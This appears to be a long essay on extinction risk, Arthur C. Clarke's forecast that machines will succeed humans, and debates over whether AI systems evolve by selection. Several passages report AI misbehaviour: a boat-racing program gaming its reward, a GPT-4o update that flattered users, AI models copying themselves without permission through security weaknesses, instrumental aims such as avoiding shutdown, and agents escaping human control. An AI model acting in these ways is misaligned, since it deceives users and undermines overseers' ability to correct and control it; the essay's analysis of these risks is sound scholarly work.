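In many groups of organisms, a species' risk of extinction seems to stay roughly constant as the species ages, so an old species is about as likely to die out next year as a young one.

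The human record is also too short to show whether intelligence has made the species safer. A species with a constant risk of extinction and an average lifespan of a million years has a 74% chance of lasting 300,000 years. If the average is ten million years, the chance is 97%. The fact that humans have lasted 300,000 years is therefore, taken alone, little reason to prefer one average to the other.

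The record of dangerous technology is far shorter. People have had nuclear weapons for 81 years. If the weapons had carried a 1% risk of human extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving until now. But its chance of surviving another thousand years at that risk would be about 1 in 23,000. Human survival so far therefore does not show that the weapons are safe enough to live with for long.

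### The upper bound on natural risk

A short record can still rule out very high risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used it to set an upper limit on the yearly risk of human extinction from all natural causes combined, including causes that nobody has thought of. If the risk is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower than that. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too, but the evidence is much weaker.

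| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk probably below | Yearly risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

An observer selection effect might make these limits too low. If humans needed a very long time to develop science, any humans able to study their own past would find a long record of survival, however dangerous the world had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the step from early humans to scientific observers. When that step had a constant probability of happening at any time, the limits less than doubled, even if the step typically took billions of years. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that became observers would have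 done so quickly, before something killed them, and would find only a short record of survival.

The correction fails if the step takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, because then no observers could have a short record. The researchers considered a fixed time implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing does not seem to have been fixed.

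The limits apply only to dangers that have not grown since prehistoric times. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that modern civilization may be fragile in ways that make old threats worse. For example, air travel can spread a natural disease, and a government might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

The limits also don't cover nuclear war or engineered diseases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the risks humans create are probably greater than the natural ones, but the evidence for this is thin. They start with President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit, but nobody knows whether one in a thousand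 is right. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. They cite an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people, which would leave about 3 billion alive.

Two of the people who calculated the limit on natural risk seem to disagree about biological weapons. Toby Ord put the chance of an engineered disease causing human extinction this century as high as 1 in 30, while Andrew Snyder-Beattie and a colleague called the chance of extinction from such weapons "extremely low".

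### Asteroids and the value of foresight

Technology can also remove dangers. No other animal could detect or deflect an approaching asteroid. Sagan therefore thought that any long-lived civilization must have radar, and that it could never give up the technology, because collisions keep sending new asteroids and comets towards the inner planets.

Asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers have now worked out the paths of about 95% of them, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. The estimate is lower because astronomers now know that nearly all of these asteroids will miss. If one were going to hit, people might have time to try to deflect it. In 2022 NASA showed that it could change the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

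Mayr objected that selection could not have prepared the survivors of one impact to prevent the next. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide strike about once every 6 million years, and most mammal species do not last that long. Species that survive an impact may do so because they are small or can eat almost anything, and neither trait helps them detect the next asteroid. The ability to deflect asteroids must therefore be a by-product of intelligence that evolved for other reasons, though it could still save the species.

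Using technology to prevent natural extinction brings little benefit in any one century, because the natural risk is already so small. Suppose that risk is below 1 in 870,000 per year, and that technology adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction per century, or about 1 in 100,000 per year. Technology would then add nearly nine times as much risk as it could possibly remove.

Over a much longer time, intelligence could remove more risk than it adds. A natural risk of 1 in 870,000 per year adds up to a 68% chance of extinction within a million years. If humans learned to control the extra danger from technology after five centuries, that danger would add up to only 0.5%. So Sagan could be right that intelligence allows a species to last for millions of years, and Hawking could also be right that it is dangerous now. The answer depends on whether the danger is temporary, which we can't determine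 from an 81-year record.

The failure to detect another civilization is very weak evidence that technological intelligence destroys its own species. Heinberg thinks one of the two most compelling explanations is that intelligent species ruin their planets before they can make contact. Hawking listed self-destruction as one of four possible explanations. The others were that life seldom begins, that it seldom becomes intelligent, and that intelligent aliens exist but have overlooked humans, which was the one he preferred. We would expect silence in all four cases. Mayr told a fable about aliens who sent signals to Earth for a billion years, gave up in 1900 and concluded that it had no intelligent life. Even if civilizations tend to be short-lived, their species may survive them, and a planet whose inhabitants had lost their radio transmitters would be as quiet as one where everybody was dead.

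## Arthur C. Clarke's case that the machine will succeed us

A species could also lose its place on Earth without war or collapse, by building something more capable than itself. Clarke expected computers to displace humans in this way. He knew the idea was old and credited Samuel Butler and J. D. Bernal, among others.

### Butler and Bernal

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* is a letter that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler compared the simple lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and asked where such rapid development was heading. He concluded that people were creating their own successors. He expected machines to treat humans one day as humans treat horses and dogs. The machines would mostly be kind, because they would need humans to build,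 feed and repair them. Butler saw that this dependence might end if machines ever became able to reproduce without human help. He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and wrote that if people found this impossible, they were slaves already. Butler was at least half joking (a footnote identifies a vestigial organ on his tobacco pipe), but his reason for expecting kindness is serious.

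In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, predicted that people would turn themselves into machines. After 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, a person would have surgeons move their brain into a short cylinder with an artificial blood supply and connect its nerves to new limbs and senses. Synthetic parts could later replace the brain cells. Bernal thought that containing no organic material would be a growing advantage in the cold of space. He called the normal human "an evolutionary dead end", but he imagined that only scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the population, would transform themselves and settle in space. Everyone else might stay on Earth in a "human zoo", so well managed that they never noticed it was one. He gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance.

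### The argument of "The Obsolescence of Man"

Clarke makes this case most fully in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Arsov transcribes the text from the 1999 edition, but his notes on this chapter record only changes of detail. In 1962, for example, Clarke thought engineers could fit a computer as complex as the brain onto one floor of the Empire State Building, and by 1999 he thought it would fit inside a skull.

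The essay was also wrong about the death of Alan Turing, the mathematician who first showed how thinking machines might work. *Space-age Odysseus* (Robinson, 1999), a review of Clarke's collected essays, quotes Clarke as writing that Turing "shot himself" a few years after publishing his results, and that it was hard not to draw a moral. Turing died of cyanide poisoning after being prosecuted for homosexuality and forced to undergo hormone treatment, and his death had little to do with his ideas about machines.

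Clarke wrote the chapter as an entertaining essay rather than a proof, but it contains an argument with six main premises:

1. Tools reshaped the apes that first used them, and so doomed those apes to extinction.
2. Technology now changes far faster than living things evolve.
3. Machines can become more intelligent than the people who make them.
4. Living tissue is a poor material for building sense organs and brains.
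5. Nearly all of space is closed to living bodies but open to machines.
6. In any union of human and machine, the living part will become such a hindrance that the union has to discard it.

Clarke concluded, "The tool we have invented is our successor."

Clarke's conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. Machines could be cleverer and tougher than people, and better suited to space, without replacing them. In Clarke's own example, he thought the ancestors of whales were the most intelligent mammals of their time and went back to the sea, yet the animals they left on land survived. He also needs to show that more capable beings displace less capable ones, and his main evidence is what he thought happened to the first users of tools.

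### Tools and the bodies of early humans

According to Clarke, an "unprepossessing primate" began using sticks and stones about a million years ago. An animal that uses tools needs skilful hands and an upright walk, but it can manage without huge canine teeth. The tool users therefore evolved into humans, and the earlier kinds died out. Clarke wrote that it would be more accurate to say that "tools invented man" than that man invented tools.

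Clarke was right that the first toolmakers were not human, but his date was much too late. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, puts the oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, at about 3.3 million years old. Their makers probably belonged to *Kenyanthropus* or *Australopithecus*, two early members of the human family. Archaeologists are unlikely to have found the first tools, so Key also used the ages of known sites to estimate that human ancestors began flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago.

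Upright walking seems to be much older than that. *Peak pressure experienced by the human hand during suspension and vertical climbing* dates the earliest fossil evidence of it to about 6 million years ago, possibly earlier. In *Earliest evidence of hominin bipedalism in Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, Williams, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a species that lived about 7 million years ago walked upright. Its limb bones look most like a chimpanzee's, but their proportions are closer to those of the human family. Other researchers have challenged earlier claims that this species walked upright. Even if those researchers are right, upright walking predates Key's estimate for the first flaked stone by about 2 million years.

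The canine teeth cause a similar problem. Apes sharpen their upper canines against a lower tooth, and *Dart and the Taung juvenile* reports that *Sahelanthropus* already had a reduced version of this arrangement.

Clarke could reply that sticks rot, so the first tools may have left no trace. Key does think the earliest members of the human family could use tools as well as chimpanzees do. But chimpanzees use such tools today and still have large canines and walk on their knuckles, so the tools alone can't explain the difference.

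Proffitt, Reeves and Bandini (2026), in *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use*, doubt that stone tools go back to the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Among chimpanzees, stone tool use seems largely limited to the western subspecies. Macaques, capuchin monkeys and sea otters also use stones to open food, so the behaviour probably began many times, wherever animals had the ability and the need. These other tool users show no sign of becoming humanlike, but this is weak evidence against Clarke, because the oldest dated chimpanzee site is about 4,300 years old, and anatomy seldom changes much in so short a time.

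The evidence for Clarke's premise is stronger for hands. Key describes experiments in which people with a stronger grip and longer fingers cut more efficiently with stone flakes. In a population that depended on tools, such people might have eaten better and raised more children. Their descendants would then have been better with tools and more dependent on them, which would have strengthened the selection for good hands. A 1.42-million-year-old hand bone of *Homo erectus* has a small projection that steadies the base of the middle finger under load. Heavy hand-axes may have caused this projection to evolve, or it may have evolved first and made hand-axes practical. Key calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Climbing makes the problem harder to solve because it loads some of the same parts of the hand as toolmaking.

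Tools may also have changed the face. Cut or pounded food needs less chewing, and the teeth of early *Homo* did become smaller. Clarke's slogan is about half right, because tools probably helped to shape a creature that already walked upright and had small canines.

The evidence that tools doomed their first users is much weaker. At Nyayanga in Kenya, researchers found teeth of *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed relative of humans, beside stone tools 2.9 million years old. *Impacted Bones* reports that many scholars think *Paranthropus* could make and use tools to some extent, though studies conflict about how easily. *Paranthropus* kept its enormous grinding teeth and never became human. By Key's dates, it was still alive when the first hand-axes appeared, more than a million years after Nyayanga. Clarke had expected "rapid obsolescence" for earlier models once the human specification began to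 appear.

The larger difficulty is that the fossils contain no case of a tool replacing its user. They suggest that tools can change their users over hundreds of thousands of years, but the apes gave way to other living creatures, some of which were their own descendants. Clarke called the change from this to a tool that replaces its user "a fascinating twist in the plot", but it means that prehistory can give his case little support.

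### Speed, materials and space

Clarke's other premises don't depend on prehistory. He had good reason to say that technology was changing much faster than living things. By his figures, engineers could pack up to 100,000 electronic components into a cubic foot in the 1950s and around a hundred million in the 1970s. That is a thousandfold increase in about twenty years, or a doubling every two years. By contrast, brains in the human lineage took roughly 3 million years to triple in size. Neither figure measures intelligence, and whether machines evolve in Darwin's sense is disputed.

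But technology has not always changed quickly. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes early stone tools from northern Kenya. La Nación's *Herramientas de piedra de hace 2,75 millones de años revelan la tecnología* reports that these tools come from three layers between 2.75 and 2.44 million years old, and that their makers flaked stone the same way throughout while the climate dried. That is about 300,000 years without a noticeable improvement, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. The rapid change Clarke described is recent and has depended on people building on one another's work. It could slow down if they ran out of money or ideas.

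In *The Mind of the Machine* (*Playboy*, 1968), Clarke wrote that once machines became intelligent, they would rapidly improve themselves. A new generation of computers might then take only a few months to develop, and the result would be a "mental explosion". He took the idea of the "ultraintelligent machine" from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had called it the last invention that people need make.

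Clarke quoted Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, to support his premise that a machine could be more intelligent than its makers. Many people in 1962 thought this was impossible because a machine only followed its makers' instructions. Wiener added that even if people could in principle understand everything a machine did, they might work it out only long after it mattered. A machine less intelligent than people could therefore escape their control through speed alone. Clarke's premise has held up very well. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, which its programmers could not have done themselves, and computers have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Clarke's dates were less accurate, and in a postscript to the 1999 edition he admitted that a computer like HAL, from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had proved far harder to build than enthusiasts had imagined.

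His best example of poor materials is the eye, which he described as a camera made of water and jelly. A reader who stares at the middle letter of the word "photography" cannot see its ends clearly. Human eyes also miss the infrared and ultraviolet, and no known animal can detect radio waves. The body is also handicapped because it must grow several billionfold while it works and constantly rebuild itself. Clarke exaggerated when he wrote that the body replaces itself completely, molecule by molecule, every few weeks. Most neurons in the cortex, and most of their DNA, are as old as the person.

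The brain is also better engineered than Clarke allowed, because it does a great deal with very little power. He called its cells wasteful of energy, but he was comparing them with the best electronic parts that physics might permit. He cited a calculation by the mathematician John von Neumann that such parts could be ten billion times more efficient than living cells. Clarke may be right about the eventual limits, but a human brain uses 300 kilocalories a day, or about 15 watts, while a single processor in a modern AI data centre can draw several hundred watts.

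Clarke also conceded that living things have an advantage over machines because they can evolve from simple beginnings, whereas a lifeless planet could hardly turn its metal ores into computers unaided. Intelligence may therefore have to start in living things, although he thought it might later discard them. Living things can also repair and reproduce themselves, but he expected this advantage to be temporary because engineers had already worked out the general principles of machines that could do both.

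The premise about space is the hardest to dispute. Clarke wrote that if the known universe shrank to the size of the Earth, the part where people can live unprotected would be the size of an atom. That was an overestimate, since at the universe's currently known size, the whole Earth would be hundreds of times narrower than an atom. Machines can tolerate far greater extremes of heat, cold and pressure than people can, and can last through journeys that take centuries. Clarke (2003) pointed out in *Tomorrow's Explorers* that only machines had left for other worlds since the last Moon landing in 1972.

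But this is a reason for machines to go somewhere else. If they are best suited to places where people can't live, machines and people have less to compete for, and people might keep the Earth because the machines have little use for it.

Clarke said least about why a union of human and machine should end with the loss of the human part. He asked whether such a partnership could be stable and replied that he had already given good reasons to think it couldn't, presumably the weaknesses of living tissue. Chess gives his view some support. In the early 2000s a good player working with a computer could beat the computer alone, but the programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. In chess, however, everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Somebody who connects their brain to a machine to see and do more might accept being slower, because without the brain nobody would be there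 to enjoy the result. Bernal tried to avoid this objection by proposing to replace the brain one cell at a time, and he claimed that consciousness would continue throughout.

### How the prediction changed

Clarke repeated his prediction for four decades, but his view of what would happen to people varied, even within the 1962 chapter. In one place he writes that machines may "think" humankind "off the face of the Earth", and in another that people end up as pampered specimens in a museum the size of the planet.

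On BBC television in 1964, in the passage that O'Toole transcribes, Clarke said that people should consider it a privilege to be "stepping stones to higher things". He compared this with the way modern humans had superseded "the Cro-Magnon and Neanderthal men". The comparison is poor. Cro-Magnons were early members of *Homo sapiens* in Europe, so no other species superseded them. The Neanderthals disappeared, but not completely, since most people alive today carry a little of their DNA.

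Clarke's 1968 Playboy article describes a much gentler future. Humans are no longer the dominant species, and Clarke suggests that a million of them might be enough for the whole planet. They wander through a land that has largely gone back to wilderness. The machines have their own culture in the deep sea or in orbit, and there are "no areas of conflict". Clarke compares these people to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who farm successfully inside a more complex society whose values they largely reject. He sees no reason why the arrangement shouldn't last "at least for many centuries". After that, the machines might leave to explore the galaxy, and people would be masters of the solar system again, perhaps reluctantly.

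By 2003 Clarke had become more cautious about the prediction. In 1962 he had written that the tool *is* our successor, but now he wrote that our tools "may well turn out to be our successors" and might make humans either extinct or irrelevant. He also said that nobody needed to keep searching for the "missing link", because "it is us". The essay nevertheless ends with the machines departing and humans left in charge of the solar system, as the 1968 article nearly does.

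In a 1968 radio interview, Clarke called organic beings an "intermediate stage". The "missing link" fits that remark best, because a link joins two things, and in 2003 Clarke said that living things had to come between lifeless matter and intelligent machines, since one could not become the other directly. "Stepping stones" fits nearly as well, but it implies that the stones are left behind, and "stage" leaves that open. The 1968 article fits least well as a description of a passing stage, because in it humans are still around after the machines have left Earth. Clarke gave the interview in the same year, so he may never have meant "intermediate" to imply that people would die out.

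### Whether higher intelligence brings cooperation

A peaceful future of this kind requires the machines to be friendly, or at least harmless. Clarke thought it absurd to expect intelligent machines to be hostile. He said people who feared them were projecting their own aggressive instincts, "inherited from the jungle", onto machines that had never lived there. He stated a general rule: "The higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness."

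The point about instincts does not establish the rule. If machines are peaceful because they never had to fight for food or mates, a stupid machine should be as peaceful as a clever one. The rule also fits living things badly. Clever capuchins die mostly in fights with one another, and humans, who are cleverer still, have built nuclear weapons. Even if humans inherited their aggression from the jungle, as Clarke could argue, their intelligence has not been enough to overcome it.

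A better argument for his rule is that cooperation is often more beneficial in the long run, and a more intelligent being should be better at seeing this. Suppose two players meet repeatedly. Each gets 3 points in a round when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 5, but the partner never cooperates again. If the chance of another round is always *p*, a player who keeps cooperating can expect a total of 3/(1 − *p*) points, and one who cheats from the start can expect 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). When *p* is 90%, cooperating brings 30 points and cheating 14. When *p* is 20%, cooperating brings 3.75 and cheating 5.25. The totals are equal when *p* is 50%.

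An intelligent player who cares only about points will cooperate when the relationship is likely to last and cheat when it isn't. Butler's machines are likely to have a lasting relationship with people, because they can't reproduce or repair themselves without them. Clarke expected machines to do both for themselves before long. If they did, they would have much less to lose by cheating, so Clarke's forecast removes Butler's reason for expecting kindness.

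Machines might still cooperate because they cared about people, but intelligence does not guarantee that they would care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at finding ways to reach goals, and a machine could use that skill to cure diseases or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom also argued that some intermediate aims, such as getting more resources and avoiding being switched off, would help with nearly any goal. A machine pursuing these aims could come into conflict with people without the malevolence that Clarke ridiculed.

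Clarke jokingly imagined something similar in his 1968 article, with machines that would kill people without being angry at them. If the machines decided that more than a million humans counted as an epidemic, he wrote, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it cannot show which are likely. It refutes Clarke's rule if he meant that intelligence must bring cooperation. But he might have meant only that the two usually go together, and whether they do in machines depends on how people build them.

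A machine does not always do what its builders want. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI described a program it had trained to score points in a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it outscored human players.

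The program became good at earning points, but the people who trained it wanted it to race. This does not look like the hostility that Clarke dismissed. A program better at earning points would not have helped its trainers, because it might only have found the lagoon sooner.

One boat game cannot show what usually happens. A fairer test of Clarke's rule would compare weaker and stronger versions of the same system in situations where getting a high score conflicts with what users want. If he was right, the stronger versions should do what users want more often. But the builders might have trained the stronger versions harder to be helpful, in which case the cooperation would come from that training and not, as Clarke thought, from intelligence.

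## Whether machines evolve, and what "successor" means

Clarke compared machines overtaking humans to modern humans overtaking the Neanderthals, as if machines were the next species in the human family. But a successor can be a biological descendant, as birds are of dinosaurs, or a rival that takes another's place. It can also be an heir, which here means a creation that takes over its makers' culture or position. Machines could succeed humans in one of these senses but not the others.

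### Neanderthals, horses and adopted children

Modern humans were mainly the Neanderthals' rivals. The two lines separated more than half a million years ago, and Neanderthals evolved in Europe and western Asia while the ancestors of modern humans lived in Africa. The last Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. The two groups had interbred by then, and people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. The pieces vary from person to person, and together they make up at least a fifth of the Neanderthal genome. Neanderthals are among the ancestors of most people alive today, but nearly all human DNA comes from the group that replaced them.

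Clarke's comparison works only if he thought of machines as rivals. Machines have no human DNA, and the Neanderthals didn't build modern humans.

Cars don't descend from horses either, but they took over the horses' work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The number fell because farmers and hauliers stopped breeding animals they no longer needed, not because cars harmed the horses directly. Nobody breeds humans for work, so they could lose every job to machines and still have children, as long as they had another way to get food and housing.

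AI systems are heirs to humans in much the way an adopted child is heir to its parents. The child gets none of the parents' genes but may get their language and property, and companies train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. But parents die whether or not they have an heir, whereas a species has no fixed lifespan, so machines could take up human culture while humans are still here. Humans and machines can share culture, since a machine that learns Shakespeare takes nothing away from human readers, but they can't both be the most intelligent kind of being on Earth.

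Most predictions of a successor are about which species or machine will be dominant. In the part of his 1863 letter that the University of Oxford reproduces, Butler asked what would succeed humans "in the supremacy of the earth". Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, expected machines to take over the "number one position", and compared humans to the dinosaurs, which had their moment of glory and departed. The comparison is odd because an asteroid, not mammals, killed all the dinosaurs except the birds, and mammals later took over many of their roles. Machines could likewise become dominant because something else had removed humans.

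### Lewontin's conditions applied to machines

Clarke said that "technological evolution" would produce the successor. The biologist Richard Lewontin provided a way to check whether this is more than a figure of speech. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), he reduced Darwin's theory to a "logical skeleton" of three principles, none of which requires DNA or even life. The principles are variation, heredity and differential reproduction, which means that some variants leave more offspring than others.

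| What might evolve | Variation | Heredity | Differential reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Designs differ in speed, price and power use | Engineers adapt earlier designs | Factories make more of the designs that sell |
| Model weights | Companies and hobbyists make many versions | Copies are exact, and adapted versions keep most of the original | People copy popular models more often |
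| Training methods | Researchers try many | Researchers learn from papers, code and colleagues | Methods that work spread |
| AI companies | Firms differ in staff, products and rules | Founders may bring habits from an old firm | Firms grow or fail but seldom produce new firms |

Chip designs meet all three conditions, though chips themselves don't, since a chip can't make another chip. But the conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists car designs, musical genres and legal systems among the things that meet them, and acknowledges that not all such things threaten people.

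Training adjusts the numbers in a model, called weights. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares this to natural selection, because training strengthens patterns that reduce errors and weakens others. However, training usually changes one set of weights step by step, without a population of competing models that reproduce. It is more like a crow learning to open a rubbish bin, except that the crow's knowledge dies with it, while a company can copy everything a model has learned.

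Making exact copies of a model's weights satisfies heredity but creates no variation. Selection can't act on a million identical copies, so the differences have to come from people or programs that change the weights. If a company trains its next model starting from random weights, the new model inherits none of the old ones. It resembles the old model because the company has reused the data and training methods.

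Training methods pass between companies, for example when researchers read a rival's paper or change jobs. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, think that natural selection becomes less effective when lineages mix like this, but mixing can speed evolution up. Bacteria evolve antibiotic resistance faster because they pick up genes for it from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares an AI system that borrows code to these bacteria.

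Companies fit the pattern of evolution by natural selection worst. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so a firm can have something like a parent, but most firms leave no offspring. Bankruptcy can remove bad firms, but without reproduction, selection can't build up improvements over generations as it does in animals.

### How much of the change is selection

Even where all three conditions hold, selection may cause only a small part of the change. Hendrycks cites the Price equation to show that Darwin's logic works outside biology, and the same equation can separate selection from redesign:

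Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of copies each individual leaves, and a bar means an average. The covariance term is the change that occurs because some types leave more copies than others. The other term is the change between the originals and their copies.

Suppose one AI model scores 4 for caution and another scores 6, for an average of 5. Customers prefer the less cautious one, so its maker produces three copies of it, while the other model gets one. The average falls to 4.5, a change of −0.5 due to selection. If engineers then retrain all four copies to be 2 points more cautious, the average rises to 6.5, so the models become more cautious overall even though selection favoured less caution.

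Mutations occur regardless of what an animal needs, but engineers can change every copy of an AI system in the direction they want. Hendrycks shows that selection will act on AI systems, but he also needs to show that it will outweigh or determine the engineers' choices.

### Who does the selecting

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with pigeons and other domestic animals, because readers already knew that breeders could transform them. Breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as life in the wild does, but it often produces very different animals. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, often by killing the aggressive ones. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, because most choose their own mates.

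By this standard, AI systems have so far been largely domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. But domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people breed dogs to fight.

Humans could remain the breeders of AI systems even if the systems designed their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models programs that write their own descendants, while people decide which ones get computing power. This resembles traditional breeding, in which farmers chose which calves to breed but didn't design them. If programs could obtain computing power for themselves, people would lose that control.

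### Hendrycks's argument and the objections

Hendrycks thinks that competition will undermine human control well before then. He expects many different AI agents, because companies and armies will want them for different jobs. Developers will adapt existing agents to make new ones, and some agents will spread more than others. This part of his argument is hard to dispute, and Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions at least minimally.

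His next premise is that competition will stop people from choosing the safest systems. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents will usually behave alike, but the rival's will earn more whenever it can commit a profitable crime undetected. Other companies will then copy the rival or lose business.

Hendrycks argues that developers give up safety for performance. As evidence, he contrasts Deep Blue, which followed rules that people could inspect, with the much more opaque systems that replaced programs like it. The example shows that developers will accept a system they don't understand if it works better, but it is weaker evidence that they will accept one that works against them.

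Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make technology safer. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much less dangerous because passengers want to survive and regulators set strict standards. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am. But plane crashes are public, whereas an AI agent that broke the law undetected would look like a success even to its owner. Competition is likely to improve safety only where customers or regulators can see the failures.

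Hendrycks also argues that natural selection tends to favour selfishness. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers will then mate again sooner. These killings cause about a quarter of cub deaths. Boudry and Friederich object that the lions evolved without a breeder. Hendrycks uses a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding when he argues that it will act on AI, but he relies on undirected selection when he predicts the result. Dog breeding meets the broad definition, and many dogs are far from selfish.

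Hendrycks anticipated this objection and wrote that people choose under pressure from their rivals, so the difference between artificial and natural selection matters little in practice. He is right that a company can't sell whatever it likes, but if its customers want obedient machines, competition will favour obedience. To support his reply, he would need evidence about what customers and armies reward.

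His use of "selfish" causes another problem. He defines selfish behaviour as spreading one's own information, often at the expense of others, intentionally or not. By this definition, an AI that takes over someone's job can count as selfish, but he also writes that selfish AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". Spreadsheet programs put many bookkeepers out of work but still do what their users ask. Selection could favour AIs that are selfish in the broad sense without making them uncooperative.

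Finally, Hendrycks argues that the usual causes of cooperation in nature won't protect people. Animals return favours, but humans may eventually have nothing to offer that machines need. Animals also help their relatives, which selection favours when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is relatedness, *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the cost to the helper. Hendrycks states this rule backwards, but his conclusion still holds, because if machines and humans have zero relatedness, no benefit to humans is large enough for selection to favour helping them.

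Dogs aren't related to humans either, but they cooperate because people chose which ones bred. Being unrelated to humans would therefore matter most if humans lost control of how AI systems reproduce. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems reproducing without supervision could become selfish and very dangerous, so the main disagreement is whether ordinary commercial competition could have the same effect.

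### The dispute over evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) takes a position between the two. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does, and warns that AI may soon move from the first to the second.

The computer program Tierra is an example of the ecosystem scenario. In it, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites that used other programs' instructions to reproduce, although nobody had designed them to. Boudry accepts the example in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* but points out that Tierra's programs never left the computer environment they ran in.

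The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI development. It uses a language model to rewrite programs that write code, tests the new versions, and keeps an archive from which it picks the next programs to rewrite. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry answers that this is breeding, because success depends mainly on coding tests that people chose. He is right that people set the tests, but a program can meet a test in a way they did not intend, as the boat that circled a lagoon for points did.

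The two sides also disagree about whether selecting AI for intelligence is safe. According to Müller and colleagues, farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape control. Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program can only choose moves. Dogs are a better example for his side, since breeders selected them for obedience.

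In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare disasters. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand disasters. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked without understanding what went on inside their animals. But a company may run a faulty model in millions of places at once, whereas a badly bred dog can bite only the people near it.

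Boudry also denies that today's AI systems deceive people in the way animals do. A moth that looks like something dangerous leaves more offspring if the trick works, but he thinks a model's spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This claim is too strong. OpenAI trained an update to its GPT-4o model partly on users' ratings, so behaviour that pleased people could become more common whether or not it was honest. The update made the model flatter users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025, which supports Boudry's view that companies select against bad behaviour, at least once they notice it.

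Müller and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI models copied themselves without permission by exploiting security weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but it could let evolution begin if the copies differed and passed on their differences. Attempts to remove the copies would then favour those that were hardest to find, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and thinks AI systems will probably escape in this way eventually. He expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses, in which well-behaved AI systems help hunt down the others.

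In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable tests for when a system has become able to evolve. The speed of reproduction would be worth measuring. Suppose a type of AI that makes up one in a thousand of the population leaves 5% more copies per generation than the rest. It would take about 142 generations to become half the population, which is less than five months if a generation lasts a day but 142 years if it lasts a year.

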